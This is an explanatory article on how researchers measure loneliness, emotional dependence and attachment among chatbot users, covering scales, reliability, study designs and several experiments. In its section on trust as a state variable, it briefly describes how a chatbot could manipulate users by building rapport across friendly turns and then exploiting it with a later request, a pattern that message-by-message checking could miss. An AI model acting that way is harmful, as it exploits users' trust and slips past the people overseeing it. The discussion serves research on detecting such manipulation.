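# Measuring emotional reliance and attachment over weeks of chatbot use

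## What is being measured, and what tracking it over weeks involves

Research on emotional reliance on chatbots tracks how users come to feel about a chatbot and the people around them over weeks or months. Emotional reliance is the habit of turning to a chatbot for comfort or support, whether or not it is harmful. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which roughly three-quarters of US teenagers had used an AI companion. Some people also bring personal troubles to general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT. Psychologists and computer scientists, some of them at the companies that make the chatbots, study the habit mainly by asking the same people the same questions several times and by using software to analyse records of conversations. They want to know a user's relational state and whether it changes over time. Relational state means the user's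 current attitude towards the chatbot, such as how much she trusts it or feels she needs it.

Suppose one such user, Nora, talks to a chatbot every night for a month. A researcher could ask her each Sunday how often she feels left out or whether she would miss the chatbot. The company's servers could supply her minutes of use. A classifier, a program that labels text, could check her messages for affective cues, which are signs of emotion or attachment. If the service went down one evening, it would be useful to know whether she went to bed, called her sister or reloaded the page for an hour.

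These records can easily disagree. Forty minutes of use may be a bedtime ritual or a struggle with a tax form. Measuring use in minutes is also a choice. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the March 2025 version of the paper on the OpenAI–MIT Media Lab trial, uses time instead of the number of messages because people who type and people who speak exchange messages at different rates. Nora's reaction to the outage comes closest to what researchers mean by emotional dependence, the feeling that one needs the chatbot and is distressed without it. But outages are rare, and a server log would record her reloads and not her distress.

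### From answers to a score

Dependence does not appear in any of these records because it is a construct, a quantity that researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from answers or behaviour. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives socioeconomic status as an example. Researchers can look up a person's income, education and occupation, but inferring status from them requires assumptions, and different assumptions yield different numbers.

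The usual tool for that step is a scale, a set of questions about one construct whose answers combine into a single number. Suppose Nora rates four statements from 1 (never) to 4 (often): that she feels left out (3), that she has nobody to confide in (2), that the people near her feel far away (3), and that she can find company when she wants it (3). A higher rating on the last statement means less loneliness, so its 3 becomes 5 − 3 = 2. Her loneliness score for the week is the mean of 3, 2, 3 and 2, which is 2.5. Some researchers weight the items by how closely each one tracks the construct, but according to *Best Practices for Developing and Validating Scales*, a primer for health and social research, the weighting generally makes little difference.

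Had Nora answered 2 to the first statement because she had just come back from a party, her score would have been 2.25. Jacobs and Wallach write any such reading as the true value plus an error. Reliability is the consistency of a measurement when somebody repeats it under the same conditions, and researchers most often estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which shows how far the items of a scale rise and fall together:

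α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances / variance of the summed score)

Here k is the number of items. If four items each have a variance of 1 and the answers are uncorrelated, the summed score has a variance of 4 and alpha is 0. If the answers are positively correlated enough to raise that variance to 10, alpha is 4/3 × (1 − 4/10) = 0.80.

At a reliability of 0.80, a fall in Nora's score from 2.5 to 2.25 shows almost nothing about her. Suppose the scores of everyone in the study have a standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) of 0.8 points. With reliability r, the typical error in one person's score is 0.8 × √(1 − r), which is 0.36 points at 0.80 and 0.25 points at 0.90. A difference between two weeks contains the errors of both, so at 0.80 it is uncertain by about half a point. In a group of 400 people, independent errors mostly cancel, leaving an uncertainty of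 about 0.025 points in the average change. A study can therefore detect a change of a few hundredths of a point in the group's average but still be unable to tell whether any given member's score changed. *All around suboptimal health*, a position paper on health measurement, records a convention that reflects this difference, requiring an alpha above 0.70 for comparing groups and 0.90 for comparing individuals.

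Alpha is calculated from a single sitting. For a month of tracking, it would also be useful to know the test–retest reliability, the correlation between people's scores on two occasions. But according to the scale-development primer, real change in the construct lowers that correlation too, so a weak correlation between two Sundays may come from a poor scale or from people whose loneliness changed.

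Averaging also doesn't remove errors that lean in one direction. Jacobs and Wallach cite a study of dating websites in which both men and women overstated their heights, men more often and by more. People who are embarrassed to need a chatbot could similarly understate their need every week and still produce a very reliable score. Validity is whether the score captures what it is supposed to capture. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a paper on language models as judges, lists several components of validity, following Jacobs and Wallach. For a measure of dependence, content validity would require questions about needing the chatbot as well as distress at its absence. Convergent validity would require agreement with other measures of dependence, and discriminant validity would fail if the score mostly tracked something else, such as general low mood. Predictive validity would require the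 score to predict how people react when an outage makes the chatbot unavailable.

The choice of measure can change a study's findings. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* reports a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. Increased social use of chatbots predicted increased loneliness on a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, use predicted no significant decline, but feeling less connected predicted later use. The researchers called the analyses exploratory and urged caution.

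### Four designs and what each can show about cause

*A guide to improve your causal inferences from observational data* sets three conditions for claiming that A causes B: A and B vary together, A comes before B, and no third factor explains the link. The common study designs differ mainly in how many of these conditions they can meet.

A single survey can show whether people who use chatbots heavily are also lonelier, but not whether the use made them lonely, whether they turned to the chatbot because they were lonely, or whether something else, such as a divorce, led to both. The results also depend on who answers. For *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) collected 4,076 responses through a pop-up that users were free to ignore. The pop-up appeared only on the ChatGPT website, although the study was about a voice feature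 that OpenAI had at first offered only on mobile devices.

Repeated surveys show the order of events. Each round of questions is called a wave, and the time between waves varies widely. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), participants chatted with a study bot once a week for a month and filled in a questionnaire after every session. Zhang and colleagues surveyed users of Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented personas, twice, about a year apart. Researchers usually relate waves to each other with regression, which fits a line predicting one quantity from others. A regression coefficient is the difference in the predicted quantity associated with a one-unit difference in a predictor, with the other predictors held equal. Zhang and colleagues found a standardized coefficient of 0.43 between intensity of chatbot use at the start and a year later, which means that somebody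 one standard deviation above the average at the start was, other things equal, 0.43 standard deviations higher at follow-up. A coefficient that relates a score to the same score at the next wave is called the carry-over.

Of the 1,182 people who began their study, 439 (37%) answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using Character.AI. The question about why people used chatbots also changed. Participants first picked a single main reason, but at the second wave they rated each reason separately, so researchers can't subtract one answer from the other to measure change. The study's claim that chatbot companionship lowers well-being by displacing human company rests on two associations. More intensive use went with less time among people (−0.17), and more time among people went with higher well-being (about 0.15). Multiplying them gives an indirect association of about −0.02.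 All three quantities come from the follow-up survey, so the order of the links is an assumption, even though the analysis controls for earlier use and earlier well-being. Unhappy people who withdraw from company and then talk to a chatbot would produce much the same figures.

A randomized trial deals with the third factor by assigning people to conditions at random, which spreads divorces, temperaments and bad winters evenly across the groups on average. If the groups later differ by more than chance can explain, the condition caused the difference. This reasoning applies only to what was randomly assigned. The OpenAI–MIT Media Lab trial assigned participants to text or one of two kinds of voice, and to a kind of topic, but they chose how long to talk beyond a daily minimum. The March 2025 version reported several differences between the assigned conditions. The later revision, *How AI and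 Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), reports no significant effects of the conditions, but consistently worse outcomes among people who chose to use the chatbot more. That second finding is an association, with the same ambiguities as a survey's. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), written jointly by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, also classes the findings on duration of use as correlations. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so any change common to all participants could have come from holidays or the season, a limitation noted in the March version.

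Platform logs record what large numbers of people did, without asking them. Phang and colleagues ran classifiers over more than 3 million ChatGPT conversations. For heavy users of the voice feature, they also fitted a straight line to each person's daily share of conversations containing a given cue. A rising line means that the cue became more frequent, but the researchers lacked the information to separate the effects of the chatbot's behaviour from those of events in the user's life. The platform did not collect even basic information such as gender.

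Analysts sometimes try to construct a comparison group from existing observational records. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) does this with matching, which finds people who resembled the companion users beforehand, and difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the comparison group from the change in the users. If expressions of loneliness rose from 4% to 7% of users' messages and from 4% to 5% among the matched others (invented figures), the estimate would be two percentage points. The study found more expression of loneliness and suicidal thoughts among users, along with more emotional and interpersonal language. The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed in parallel, which may not hold because people tend to take up a companion when something in their lives has changed.

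### Differences between people and change within one person

Time order and comparison groups do not settle whom a finding describes. Suppose Nora has a neighbour, Tom, who uses the same chatbot less, and researchers measure each of them once a week for three weeks.

| | Minutes a day | Loneliness score |
|---|---|---|
| Nora, week 1 | 20 | 3.25 |
| Nora, week 2 | 30 | 3.00 |
| Nora, week 3 | 40 | 2.75 |
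| Tom, week 1 | 0 | 1.75 |
| Tom, week 2 | 10 | 1.50 |
| Tom, week 3 | 20 | 1.25 |

Nora averages 30 minutes and a loneliness score of 3.0, while Tom averages 10 minutes and 1.5. The gap between their averages is a between-person difference, and it shows the heavier user to be lonelier, by 0.075 points for each extra minute. Each person's movement around their own usual level is within-person change. For both Nora and Tom, each extra minute in a week goes with a score 0.025 points lower. An analyst who pooled all six rows and ignored whose they were would get a rising line, and might conclude that Nora should cut down. Her own record doesn't support that conclusion, but it does not prove that the chatbot makes her less lonely either, since she may simply have more time to chat in weeks when she feels better.

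*Simpson's paradox in psychological science* (Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues, 2013) collects cases of such reversals. For example, people who respond faster on mental tests tend to be more accurate, but any one person makes more mistakes when hurrying. Full reversals may not be common, as they appeared in 1.67% of random tables in a simulation the paper cites. But an association that is only weaker or absent at one level can also mislead. *Association Between the Severity of Depressive Symptoms and Human-Smartphone Interactions* reports a mismatch of this kind in smartphone use, which is close to the case of chatbots. People showed more loss of interest, a symptom of depression, when they used fewer apps than was usual for them, but people who habitually used fewer apps than others showed no significant difference in loss of interest.

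Patterns across people are a safe guide to patterns within a person over time when the two match, a condition called ergodicity. Mistry, Branigan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, give two requirements for it: that everybody follows the same statistical model, and that the model does not change over time. In brain scans and reaction times from more than 4,000 children and adolescents, they found that associations across people differed from those within a person, and often reversed. Loneliness and chatbot use differ from reaction times, but neither requirement seems more likely to hold for people in the first month of a new habit.

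Most of the coefficients in this field mix differences between people with changes within a person. Zhang and colleagues' coefficient of 0.43 would be positive even if heavy users had simply been heavy users all along, and two waves of data provide only one change per person from which to estimate within-person effects.

### Why some researchers want a state variable

Formal models of influence need a quantity that describes one person and changes over time. Chen et al. (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, treat a person's trust as hidden from the robot, which estimates it from what the person does and may act to change it when that will bring the team more reward later. Work on dialogue has adopted the same approach. *DialToM* (2026), a test of how well language models reason about speakers' minds, adds trust to the usual list of mental states because it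 builds up turn by turn and underlies persuasion. *PhySE* (2026), a study of social-engineering attacks, represents the target's trust as a hidden score that changes with every turn and on which compliance depends. If the team's reward is replaced with the interest of whoever runs the chatbot, the same structure describes manipulation, in which friendly turns raise trust or rapport and a later request exploits it. Somebody who checks messages one at a time could find nothing wrong with the friendliness, whereas a model that carries trust forward can connect it to the request. For that, trust has to work as a state variable, which means that its present value and the next input are enough to predict what follows without the earlier history. These models update trust with every exchange, whereas Nora fills in her questionnaire only on Sundays.

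## Loneliness and social contact

Loneliness is an unpleasant state in which someone has less social connection than they want, a definition that *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) takes from the psychologists Daniel Perlman and Letitia Anne Peplau. *Measuring loneliness* (2023), a study of a three-item loneliness scale, adds that the shortfall can be in the number of relationships or in their quality. Loneliness is a feeling, whereas isolation is having few contacts, so a person can be lonely in company or live alone without being lonely.

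People can be isolated without being lonely, like a retired man who lives alone, phones his sister once a month and likes it that way. A woman whose husband comes home every evening but barely talks to her is lonely despite the daily contact. Counting contacts would wrongly identify the man as lonely and miss the woman. A questionnaire about feelings should be more accurate, though how much more depends on its questions.

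### The UCLA scale and its eight-item form

The most widely used loneliness questionnaire comes from the University of California, Los Angeles. *Developing a measure of loneliness* (1978) introduced it as a set of 20 items with an alpha of 0.96 and a correlation of 0.73 between scores two months apart. In the 1980 revision, respondents rate 20 statements from 1 (never) to 4 (often), and researchers reverse the scores for the favourable statements before adding up the total. A third version, from 1996, turns the statements into questions that begin "How often do you feel". The standard instructions don't specify a time period, so respondents have to decide whether "often" refers to this week or to their lives in general.

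In 1987, Ron Hays and Robin DiMatteo selected eight items from the revised scale to make a short form, the ULS-8. It has six unfavourable statements and two favourable ones. The invented answers below show how the recluse and the unhappy wife might fill it in, with the scores for the favourable items already reversed.

| ULS-8 statement | Recluse | Wife |
|---|---|---|
| I lack companionship | 2 | 3 |
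| There is no one I can turn to | 3 | 2 |
| I am an outgoing person (reversed) | 4 | 1 |
| I feel left out | 1 | 3 |
| I feel isolated from others | 2 | 3 |
| I can find companionship when I want it (reversed) | 3 | 2 |
| I am unhappy being so withdrawn | 1 | 1 |
| People are around me but not with me | 1 | 4 |
| **Mean of all eight** | **2.13** | **2.38** |
| **Mean of "lack companionship", "left out" and "isolated"** | **1.67** | **3.00** |

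The two people's scores on the full eight items differ by a quarter of a point, which is less than the typical error in a single score at a reliability of 0.80. Both scores are close to 2.22, the average at the start of the OpenAI–MIT Media Lab trial, according to the March 2025 version of the paper by Fang and colleagues. The recluse scores near that average because he is shy and has few people to call, neither of which bothers him. On the three items in the last row, the two people differ by 1.33 points.

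Researchers published those three items as a separate scale in 2004, for use in long surveys. Many papers call it the three-item UCLA scale. Maher, Dragostinov and colleagues, in *Reclassifying the UCLA ‘Loneliness’ Scales*, object to the name because the short scale and the longer scale it came from measure different things. They analysed answers to the revised scale from 21,589 people in an online survey about touch. The items fell roughly into three clusters: having people to rely on, feeling lonely, and belonging to a community. All three items of the short scale come from the second cluster.

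In a follow-up, 352 people in pairs (mostly couples and friends) rated themselves and each other, which allowed the researchers to correct for random error and each person's rating habits. After the correction, the three-item scale correlated at 0.97 with the statement "I often feel lonely". A different set of three items, chosen to match the full scale as closely as possible, correlated at 0.82 with that statement and at −0.84 with a measure of social support. So the full scale seems to measure missing support about as much as loneliness. The ULS-8 probably does too, since it shares 88% of its variance with the full scale, or 78% after adjusting for the items they have in common.

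Some researchers dispute that the scale has several parts. *Psychometric Evaluation of Three Versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale*, a study of sexual minority men in Taiwan, cites research that attributed the extra clusters to wording, since people may answer favourable statements differently from unfavourable ones whatever the subject. The paired ratings partly address this objection, because how one person answers does not affect how a partner fills in the form. But both samples were self-selected, and the authors do not claim that they represent the general population.

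The ULS-8 is reliable enough for comparing groups. The Taiwanese study cites an alpha of 0.84 from earlier work, and *Network analysis of sleep disorders, anxiety, and loneliness* obtained 0.77 among older adults. The second study labelled its answers never, sometimes, often and always, whereas the revised UCLA scale uses never, rarely, sometimes and often. A score of 3 therefore means "often" in the second study and "sometimes" in the Taiwanese one, so their averages are not directly comparable.

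For the ULS-8, the trial paper cites Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2020), *Development and validation of a 6‐item Revised UCLA Loneliness Scale (RULS‐6)*, which validates a form with six items, not eight. The researchers used answers from 205 students to cut the 20 items to six, then tested the shorter form on 324 other students and 190 psychiatric outpatients. They kept items that fit a Rasch model, in which the chance of a given answer depends only on how lonely the person is and how strongly the item is worded. The six items measured a single dimension, with an alpha of 0.83. The citation error does not affect the trial's scores, but the cited evidence for a one-dimensional scale applies to a different set of questions, so support for the ULS-8 has to come from studies like the two above.

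### Counting contacts with the Lubben scale

The Lubben Social Network Scale measures isolation rather than loneliness. James Lubben published the original ten-item version for older people in 1988, and a six-item version followed in 2006. The short version asks three questions about relatives and the same three about friends: how many the respondent sees or hears from at least once a month, how many they can talk to about private matters, and how many they could call on for help. Each answer scores from 0 (none) to 5 (nine or more). A total below 12 out of 30 indicates a risk of isolation. Published estimates of the scale's internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) are around 0.8.

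Like the average answer on this scale, the trial's socialization score runs from 0 to 5 and covers family and friends. In the March 2025 version, participants started at an average of 3.23. If that average includes all six items, it corresponds to a total of about 19, well above the threshold. The recluse, with one sister and no friends, would score 3 out of 30.

Fang and colleagues measured both loneliness (with the ULS-8) and social contact (with the Lubben scale) to separate the experience of isolation from actual isolation. The two scales separate them only partly, because four of the six Lubben questions are about people to confide in or call on, and the ULS-8 includes the statement "There is no one I can turn to". The scores would therefore be correlated even if loneliness and contact were unrelated.

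The Lubben scale is also slow to show change because it counts the people someone is in contact with, not the hours they spend together. If a participant gave up a weekly dinner with her sister to stay in and talk to a chatbot, but still phoned her every month, her score would stay the same. In a four-week study, a question about monthly contact covers the month before the study when asked at the start, and the entire study when asked at the end. It could register the loss of a friend but would probably miss a gradual withdrawal from company, which is the harm that most worries people about companion chatbots.

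### Relief after fifteen minutes

De Freitas and colleagues used the three-item scale, with answers on a 100-point scale, to measure how lonely people felt at that moment. In an experiment in April 2023, they randomly assigned online workers to one of five 15-minute activities and measured loneliness immediately before and after. The chatbot, called Jessie, ran on a version of GPT-3 instructed to be a talkative companion.

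| Activity | People analysed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Chatting with the same bot, presented as a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The three kinds of chat lowered loneliness by 7 to 10 points. YouTube had no significant effect, and sitting alone with one's thoughts made people lonelier. But the groups are small. The researchers excluded 305 of the 601 recruits for failing a question about what they had been asked, although the results held with these people included. The second row includes only the 37% who believed they were talking to a human. They may differ from those who didn't believe it, so random assignment no longer ensures a fair comparison. The groups' starting loneliness also differed by as much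 as 11 points, and a group that happens to start high will tend to fall anyway.

A later experiment with 1,381 people is more convincing. All of them chatted for 15 minutes with a bot based on the same GPT-4 model, and only the bot's instructions and presentation varied. A caring companion lowered loneliness from 36.3 to 27.5. A formal assistant that could discuss any subject but gave no emotional responses lowered it from 35.8 to 33.7. A bot that handled only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion left it unchanged. The difference must therefore come from what the bots wrote or how the researchers presented them.

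The proposed explanation is feeling heard, the sense that someone has received one's words with attention and respect. On a 100-point scale, participants rated the companion 71 for making them feel heard, the assistant 25 and the restricted bot 12. In a statistical analysis, these ratings accounted for most of the difference in loneliness, and how competent the bot seemed accounted for a smaller part. However, participants gave the ratings after the chat, along with their second loneliness score, so those who left in a good mood could have rated everything more favorably, which would produce similar figures.

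Participants may also have reported the relief they thought the researchers wanted. They knew the study was about loneliness, and after fifteen minutes with a sympathetic listener they could guess the expected result. In the week-long experiment below, a separate group only imagined the chats and predicted how lonely they would feel before and after each one. Their predictions implied a drop of 4.4 points, about three-quarters of the 5.9-point drop among people who actually chatted. A final experiment left out the questions before the chat, which made its purpose less obvious, and again found lower loneliness after a companion chat. This reduces the problem, but expectations can still influence the answers people give afterwards.

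### Whether the relief lasts until the next day

To follow the effect over time, De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to the companion for 15 minutes a day for a week in April 2024. The bot now kept short notes about each user from one day to the next. A control group answered the loneliness questions once a day and did nothing else. The analysis covers the 314 people in the chatbot group and the 362 in the control group who finished all seven days.

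Over the week, loneliness averaged 36.6 before a chat and 30.7 after it. The drop was larger on the first day and similar on the others. After chatting, people were also less lonely than the control group, and the difference was significant on four of the seven days.

Scores taken before each chat are more useful than after-chat scores for judging whether the relief lasted. Comparing after-chat scores with the control group's can't show this, because only the chatbot group had just had a conversation. In the paper's regression, after-chat scores fell by 0.92 points a day and the gap between before and after narrowed by 0.43 points a day, so before-chat scores fell by 1.35 points a day. The control group's scores fell by 1.42 points a day. People who had talked to a companion the evening before therefore started the next session no better off than if they had just filled in the form. The chatbot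 group's average before its chats was also no lower, at 36.6, compared with 35.0 in the control group on the third day and 33.1 on the fifth.

In Harvard Gazette's *When lonely hearts turn to AI*, Julian De Freitas says that chatbots relieve loneliness temporarily and that people do not begin the next day less lonely. He still considers the relief worth celebrating, and reports that the loneliest people benefit most. Some of that pattern would appear even if chatbots had no effect, because people who score unusually high on loneliness once tend to score closer to their average the next time, even 15 minutes later.

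Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain at Harvard and MIT, drew a more worrying conclusion in the same discussion. Relief that is gone by morning gives a lonely person a reason to come back, and he thinks this pattern suggests an addictive technology. The experiment can't show which interpretation is right, because the researchers told participants to return every day and paid them a bonus for finishing. Their attendance is therefore not evidence of whether the relief brought them back.

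### Two weeks with a bot, a stranger or a journal

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues (2026) measured loneliness over a longer period. They assigned 296 first-semester students to one of three daily activities for two weeks, according to the University of British Columbia's own account, *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (UBC News). One group texted a randomly chosen fellow student. Another chatted with Sam, a bot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. All participants completed the UCLA scale before the study and on the fifteenth day, with short surveys in between.

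Only the students who texted a peer were less lonely at the end. Chatting with the chatbot Sam reduced loneliness no more than keeping the journal, although students reported less negative mood after a chat than after writing their journal sentence. 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot* reports that loneliness fell by about 9% in the peer group and about 2% in each of the other two.

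Percentages are an awkward measure of change on such a scale because they depend on where the numbering starts. A fall from 2.00 to 1.82 is 9% on a scale from 1 to 4, but 18% if the same answers are numbered from 0 to 3. As a rough estimate, if the students started at 2 ("rarely" on the revised scale), the peer group's advantage over the journal would be about 0.14 points. If their scores were as spread out as those in the OpenAI–MIT trial (a standard deviation of 0.77 in the March 2025 version), that is just under a fifth of a standard deviation, a small effect close to the 0.20 that De Freitas and colleagues report for the average daily drop.

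With about 99 students in each group, the study could easily have missed an effect of the chatbot half that size. On the same assumptions, and with scores two weeks apart correlating at about 0.7, the difference between two groups has a standard error of roughly 0.08 points, or a 95% margin of about 0.16 points either way. The finding that Sam was no better than a journal therefore rules out a large lasting benefit but not a slight one.

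The peers also had some advantages that have little to do with conversation. *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness* (Petrova, 2026) mentions that the pairs met briefly in person before they began. A fellow student can also suggest a study group or turn up at the same party. *The human advantage we’re not leveraging* (Freeland Fisher) reports that 37% of the students in pairs exchanged contact details. If the UCLA scale partly measures whether people have somebody to turn to, gaining an acquaintance should lower the score directly, and a chatbot could do the same only for students who count it as somebody. The three-item scale would have been a fairer test of how lonely they felt.

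Sam did worse than the human peers even though its messages expressed more empathy than theirs. Students responded with empathy more often to a person than to the bot. Li suggests that people need to give support as well as receive it, which fits the data, though the researchers did not assign students to give more or less support. Freeland Fisher points out that the researchers had instructed Sam not to press for personal disclosures, and that commercial companions may be less restrained.

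After the study ended, 14% of the chatbot group kept talking to Sam, while 33% of the peer group kept in touch with their peer. This is weak evidence against Epstein's worry, at least for this bot and these students. Most of the students were not very lonely at the start, so they had little reason to return to Sam for relief.

### How both results can be true, and how often to ask

The two sets of experiments appear to conflict only if loneliness is a single quantity. De Freitas's participants reported how they felt minutes after a chat, while Li's students reported how often they felt lonely in general, possibly hours after their last conversation with Sam.

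Suppose Nora's nightly chat lowers her momentary loneliness by 6 points out of 100, and the remaining relief halves every two hours (an invented rate). Her loneliness is then 1.5 points below its usual level after four hours and 0.2 points below it after ten. Over the whole day, the relief averages about 0.7 points out of 100, or 0.02 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The smallest possible change in her ULS-8 average is one step on one item, or 0.125 points, so her questionnaire would look the same after two weeks even if every chat helped her.

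This explanation fits the before-chat scores in the week-long experiment, but nobody has confirmed it. The studies also differ in other ways. One recruited adults of about 40 online and used fixed 15-minute chats, while the other followed new students, with eight to ten messages a day. The bots were different too. If the immediate drop in loneliness is mostly people reporting what they expect to feel, there was little relief to wear off. Chatting could also reduce loneliness at first but increase it over time, which would fit the link between social use and later isolation in the 12-month survey of four Western countries.

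To settle the matter, studies would need to measure loneliness over both hours and weeks. Asking people how lonely they feel one, three and eight hours after a chat would show how fast the relief fades, which scores taken immediately afterwards and the next day cannot. Asking at random times would also show this, without reminding people of the bot. A questionnaire every few weeks is enough to measure lasting loneliness, provided that people fill it in a fixed time after their last chat. If Nora answers on Sunday night just after closing the app, and Tom answers on Sunday morning, part of the difference between their scores will come from the time of day. Heavy users are more likely to have chatted recently when surveyed, so careless timing could make heavy use look better than it is.

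It makes no sense to have someone rate an item like "I am an outgoing person" every three hours. The three-item scale suits frequent use better, although it is noisier. Maher and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between scores 10 to 14 days apart, about the same as the correlation for the original 20 items over two months.

Frequent questions can distort the results. The control group in the week-long experiment only answered questions, yet its loneliness fell by 1.42 points a day, or about 8.5 points from the first day to the seventh, more than the 5.9-point drop from a chat. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that the daily check-ins may have felt caring. People may also report more distress the first time they see a question than the fifth. Either way, a study that tracked chatbot users every day without a comparison group answering on the same schedule could show a substantial improvement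 that the chatbot did not cause.

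## Emotional dependence, attachment and problematic use

A loneliness score reflects a user's relationships with other people, so it can stay the same while the user's feelings about the chatbot change a great deal. Besides emotional dependence, researchers mainly study attachment and problematic use. Attachment is a bond in which a person seeks closeness, comfort and security from a particular figure and feels distress when separated from it. Problematic use is compulsive or excessive use that harms other parts of life. Emotional reliance is only a habit and can occur without emotional dependence, attachment or problematic use.

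Suppose a nurse tells ChatGPT about her shift every evening. If the service closed, she would switch to a rival the same night and not miss it. A widower opens Replika, a companion app, a few times a year, usually around the anniversary of his wife's death, and always talks to the same character. He gets by without the character for months at a time, but he would grieve if the company deleted it. A student spends six hours a day asking ChatGPT questions. She has missed two deadlines but has no feelings about the chatbot.

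| | Emotional reliance | Emotional dependence | Attachment | Problematic use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Yes | No | No | No |
| Widower | A few times a year | Only if the loss is permanent | Probably | No |
| Student | No | No | No | Yes |

Ranking users by minutes of use would put the student first and the widower last, even though the widower would be hurt more if the service closed. The student's case is plausible. A Neuroscience News summary of research on people's accounts of chatbot addiction lists endless question-and-answer loops as one pattern, separate from emotional attachment and from escape into role-play.

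More than one of these notions can also apply to the same person. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI's new normal* describes Abbey, a 45-year-old single mother who considers herself married to a companion that runs on ChatGPT. She is working with a human therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight.

### What the scales ask

Sirvent-Ruiz and colleagues published the nine-item Affective Dependence Scale (ADS-9) in 2022 to measure dependence on another person. Yu and colleagues developed the Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale (PCUS), published in 2024, specifically for a chatbot. The OpenAI–MIT Media Lab trial used the ADS-9 to measure emotional dependence and the PCUS to measure problematic use. Using both scales is better than using one here because either problem can occur without the other. A student might neglect her work, for example, without needing the chatbot for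 comfort.

Neither notion can be measured by hours of use alone. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, describes problematic use as losing control over the habit, letting it crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite conflict and real harm. A translator can work with ChatGPT all day without meeting any of these conditions, but a scale of problematic use that counted long hours as a symptom would still flag her.

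Yang and Oshio (2025) based the Experiences in Human-AI Relationships Scale on a framework from research on couples. Like much research on adult attachment, the scale uses two dimensions: anxiety, which is worry about the relationship and a wish for reassurance, and avoidance, which is discomfort with closeness. Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding*, gave Chinese chatbot users a version with four anxiety items and three avoidance items. One anxiety item is about often wanting the AI to express intimacy and commitment, and one avoidance item is about preferring to keep it at a distance. Among the 474 people who saw their AI as more than a tool or assistant, alpha was 0.89 for anxiety and 0.74 for avoidance. The paper gives the answer format as 1 to 5 but reports an average anxiety score of 5.37, so the answers may have actually run from 1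 to 7. That would not affect alpha or the correlations, but the uncertainty about the format makes the averages useless for comparison with other studies.

Chen and colleagues mainly aimed to build a new questionnaire from users' own descriptions. They interviewed 52 people aged 18 to 35 who had emotional interactions with an AI, 35 of whom called it a romantic partner and 17 a friend. The team turned recurring themes into statements, had experts review them, and tested 49 of them on the 474 users. They ran a factor analysis, which groups items whose scores rise and fall together, on half of these users and checked whether the same grouping held in the other half. The resulting Human–AI Affective Bonding Inventory (HAABI) has 20 items, each rated from 1 to 5, in four groups of five. The last two columns below show invented scores for the nurse and the widower.

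| HAABI subscale | An item in paraphrase | Alpha | Nurse | Widower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional realism | The AI really cares about me | 0.82 | 3 | 3 |
| Separation anxiety | I would be heartbroken if an update made it forget me | 0.80 | 1 | 4 |
| Emotional investment | I tell the AI about my daily life | 0.76 | 4 | 2 |
| Romantic intimacy | I enjoy intimate interactions with the AI | 0.77 | 2 | 1 |
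| **Total (mean)** | | **0.91** | **2.5** | **2.5** |

A model that split the HAABI's 20 items into four groups fitted the data clearly better than one in which they all measured a single thing. Two users can have the same total score when one would barely mind losing the chatbot and the other would mourn it. Anyone who wants to measure dependence with the HAABI should therefore look at the separation-anxiety subscale, even though the total is more reliable.

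The total tracks how people describe the relationship. It averaged 2.23 among people who called the AI a tool or assistant, 3.59 among those who called it a confidant or emotional outlet, and 4.17 among those who called it a friend, partner or family member. This is a fairly easy test, because people who have just classified an AI as their partner will probably agree that the bond is mutual. The total's correlation of 0.44 with the emotional share of a person's conversations is more informative. Its correlation with daily time is only 0.27, which means that time accounts for about 7% of the differences in bonding and is a poor measure of it on its own.

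The inventory has two weaknesses for tracking people over weeks. First, Chen and colleagues dropped every item in which agreement would indicate a weaker bond, because these items formed a separate group, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read will appear more attached than they are. Second, people with strong bonds already score near the top of the scale. Someone who starts at 4.17 can rise by at most 0.83 points, however much closer to the AI they become. The scores of the 474 people had a standard deviation of 0.53, which together with an alpha of 0.91 implies a typical error of about 0.16 points in one score and 0.23 in the difference between two. An individual's score would have to change by nearly half a point before a researcher could be confident that the change was not just measurement error.

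*Measuring Love Toward AI* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents the Love Attitudes Scale toward AI (LAS-AI), which is specifically about romance. The scale follows J. A. Lee's theory that people love in six styles. It has four items per style, rated from 1 to 7, and covers the AI lover's looks (Eros), treating the relationship as a game (Ludus), companionship (Storge), jealousy (Mania), usefulness (Pragma) and self-sacrifice (Agape). The six groups of items held up in a second sample, and alpha ranged from 0.76 to 0.90.

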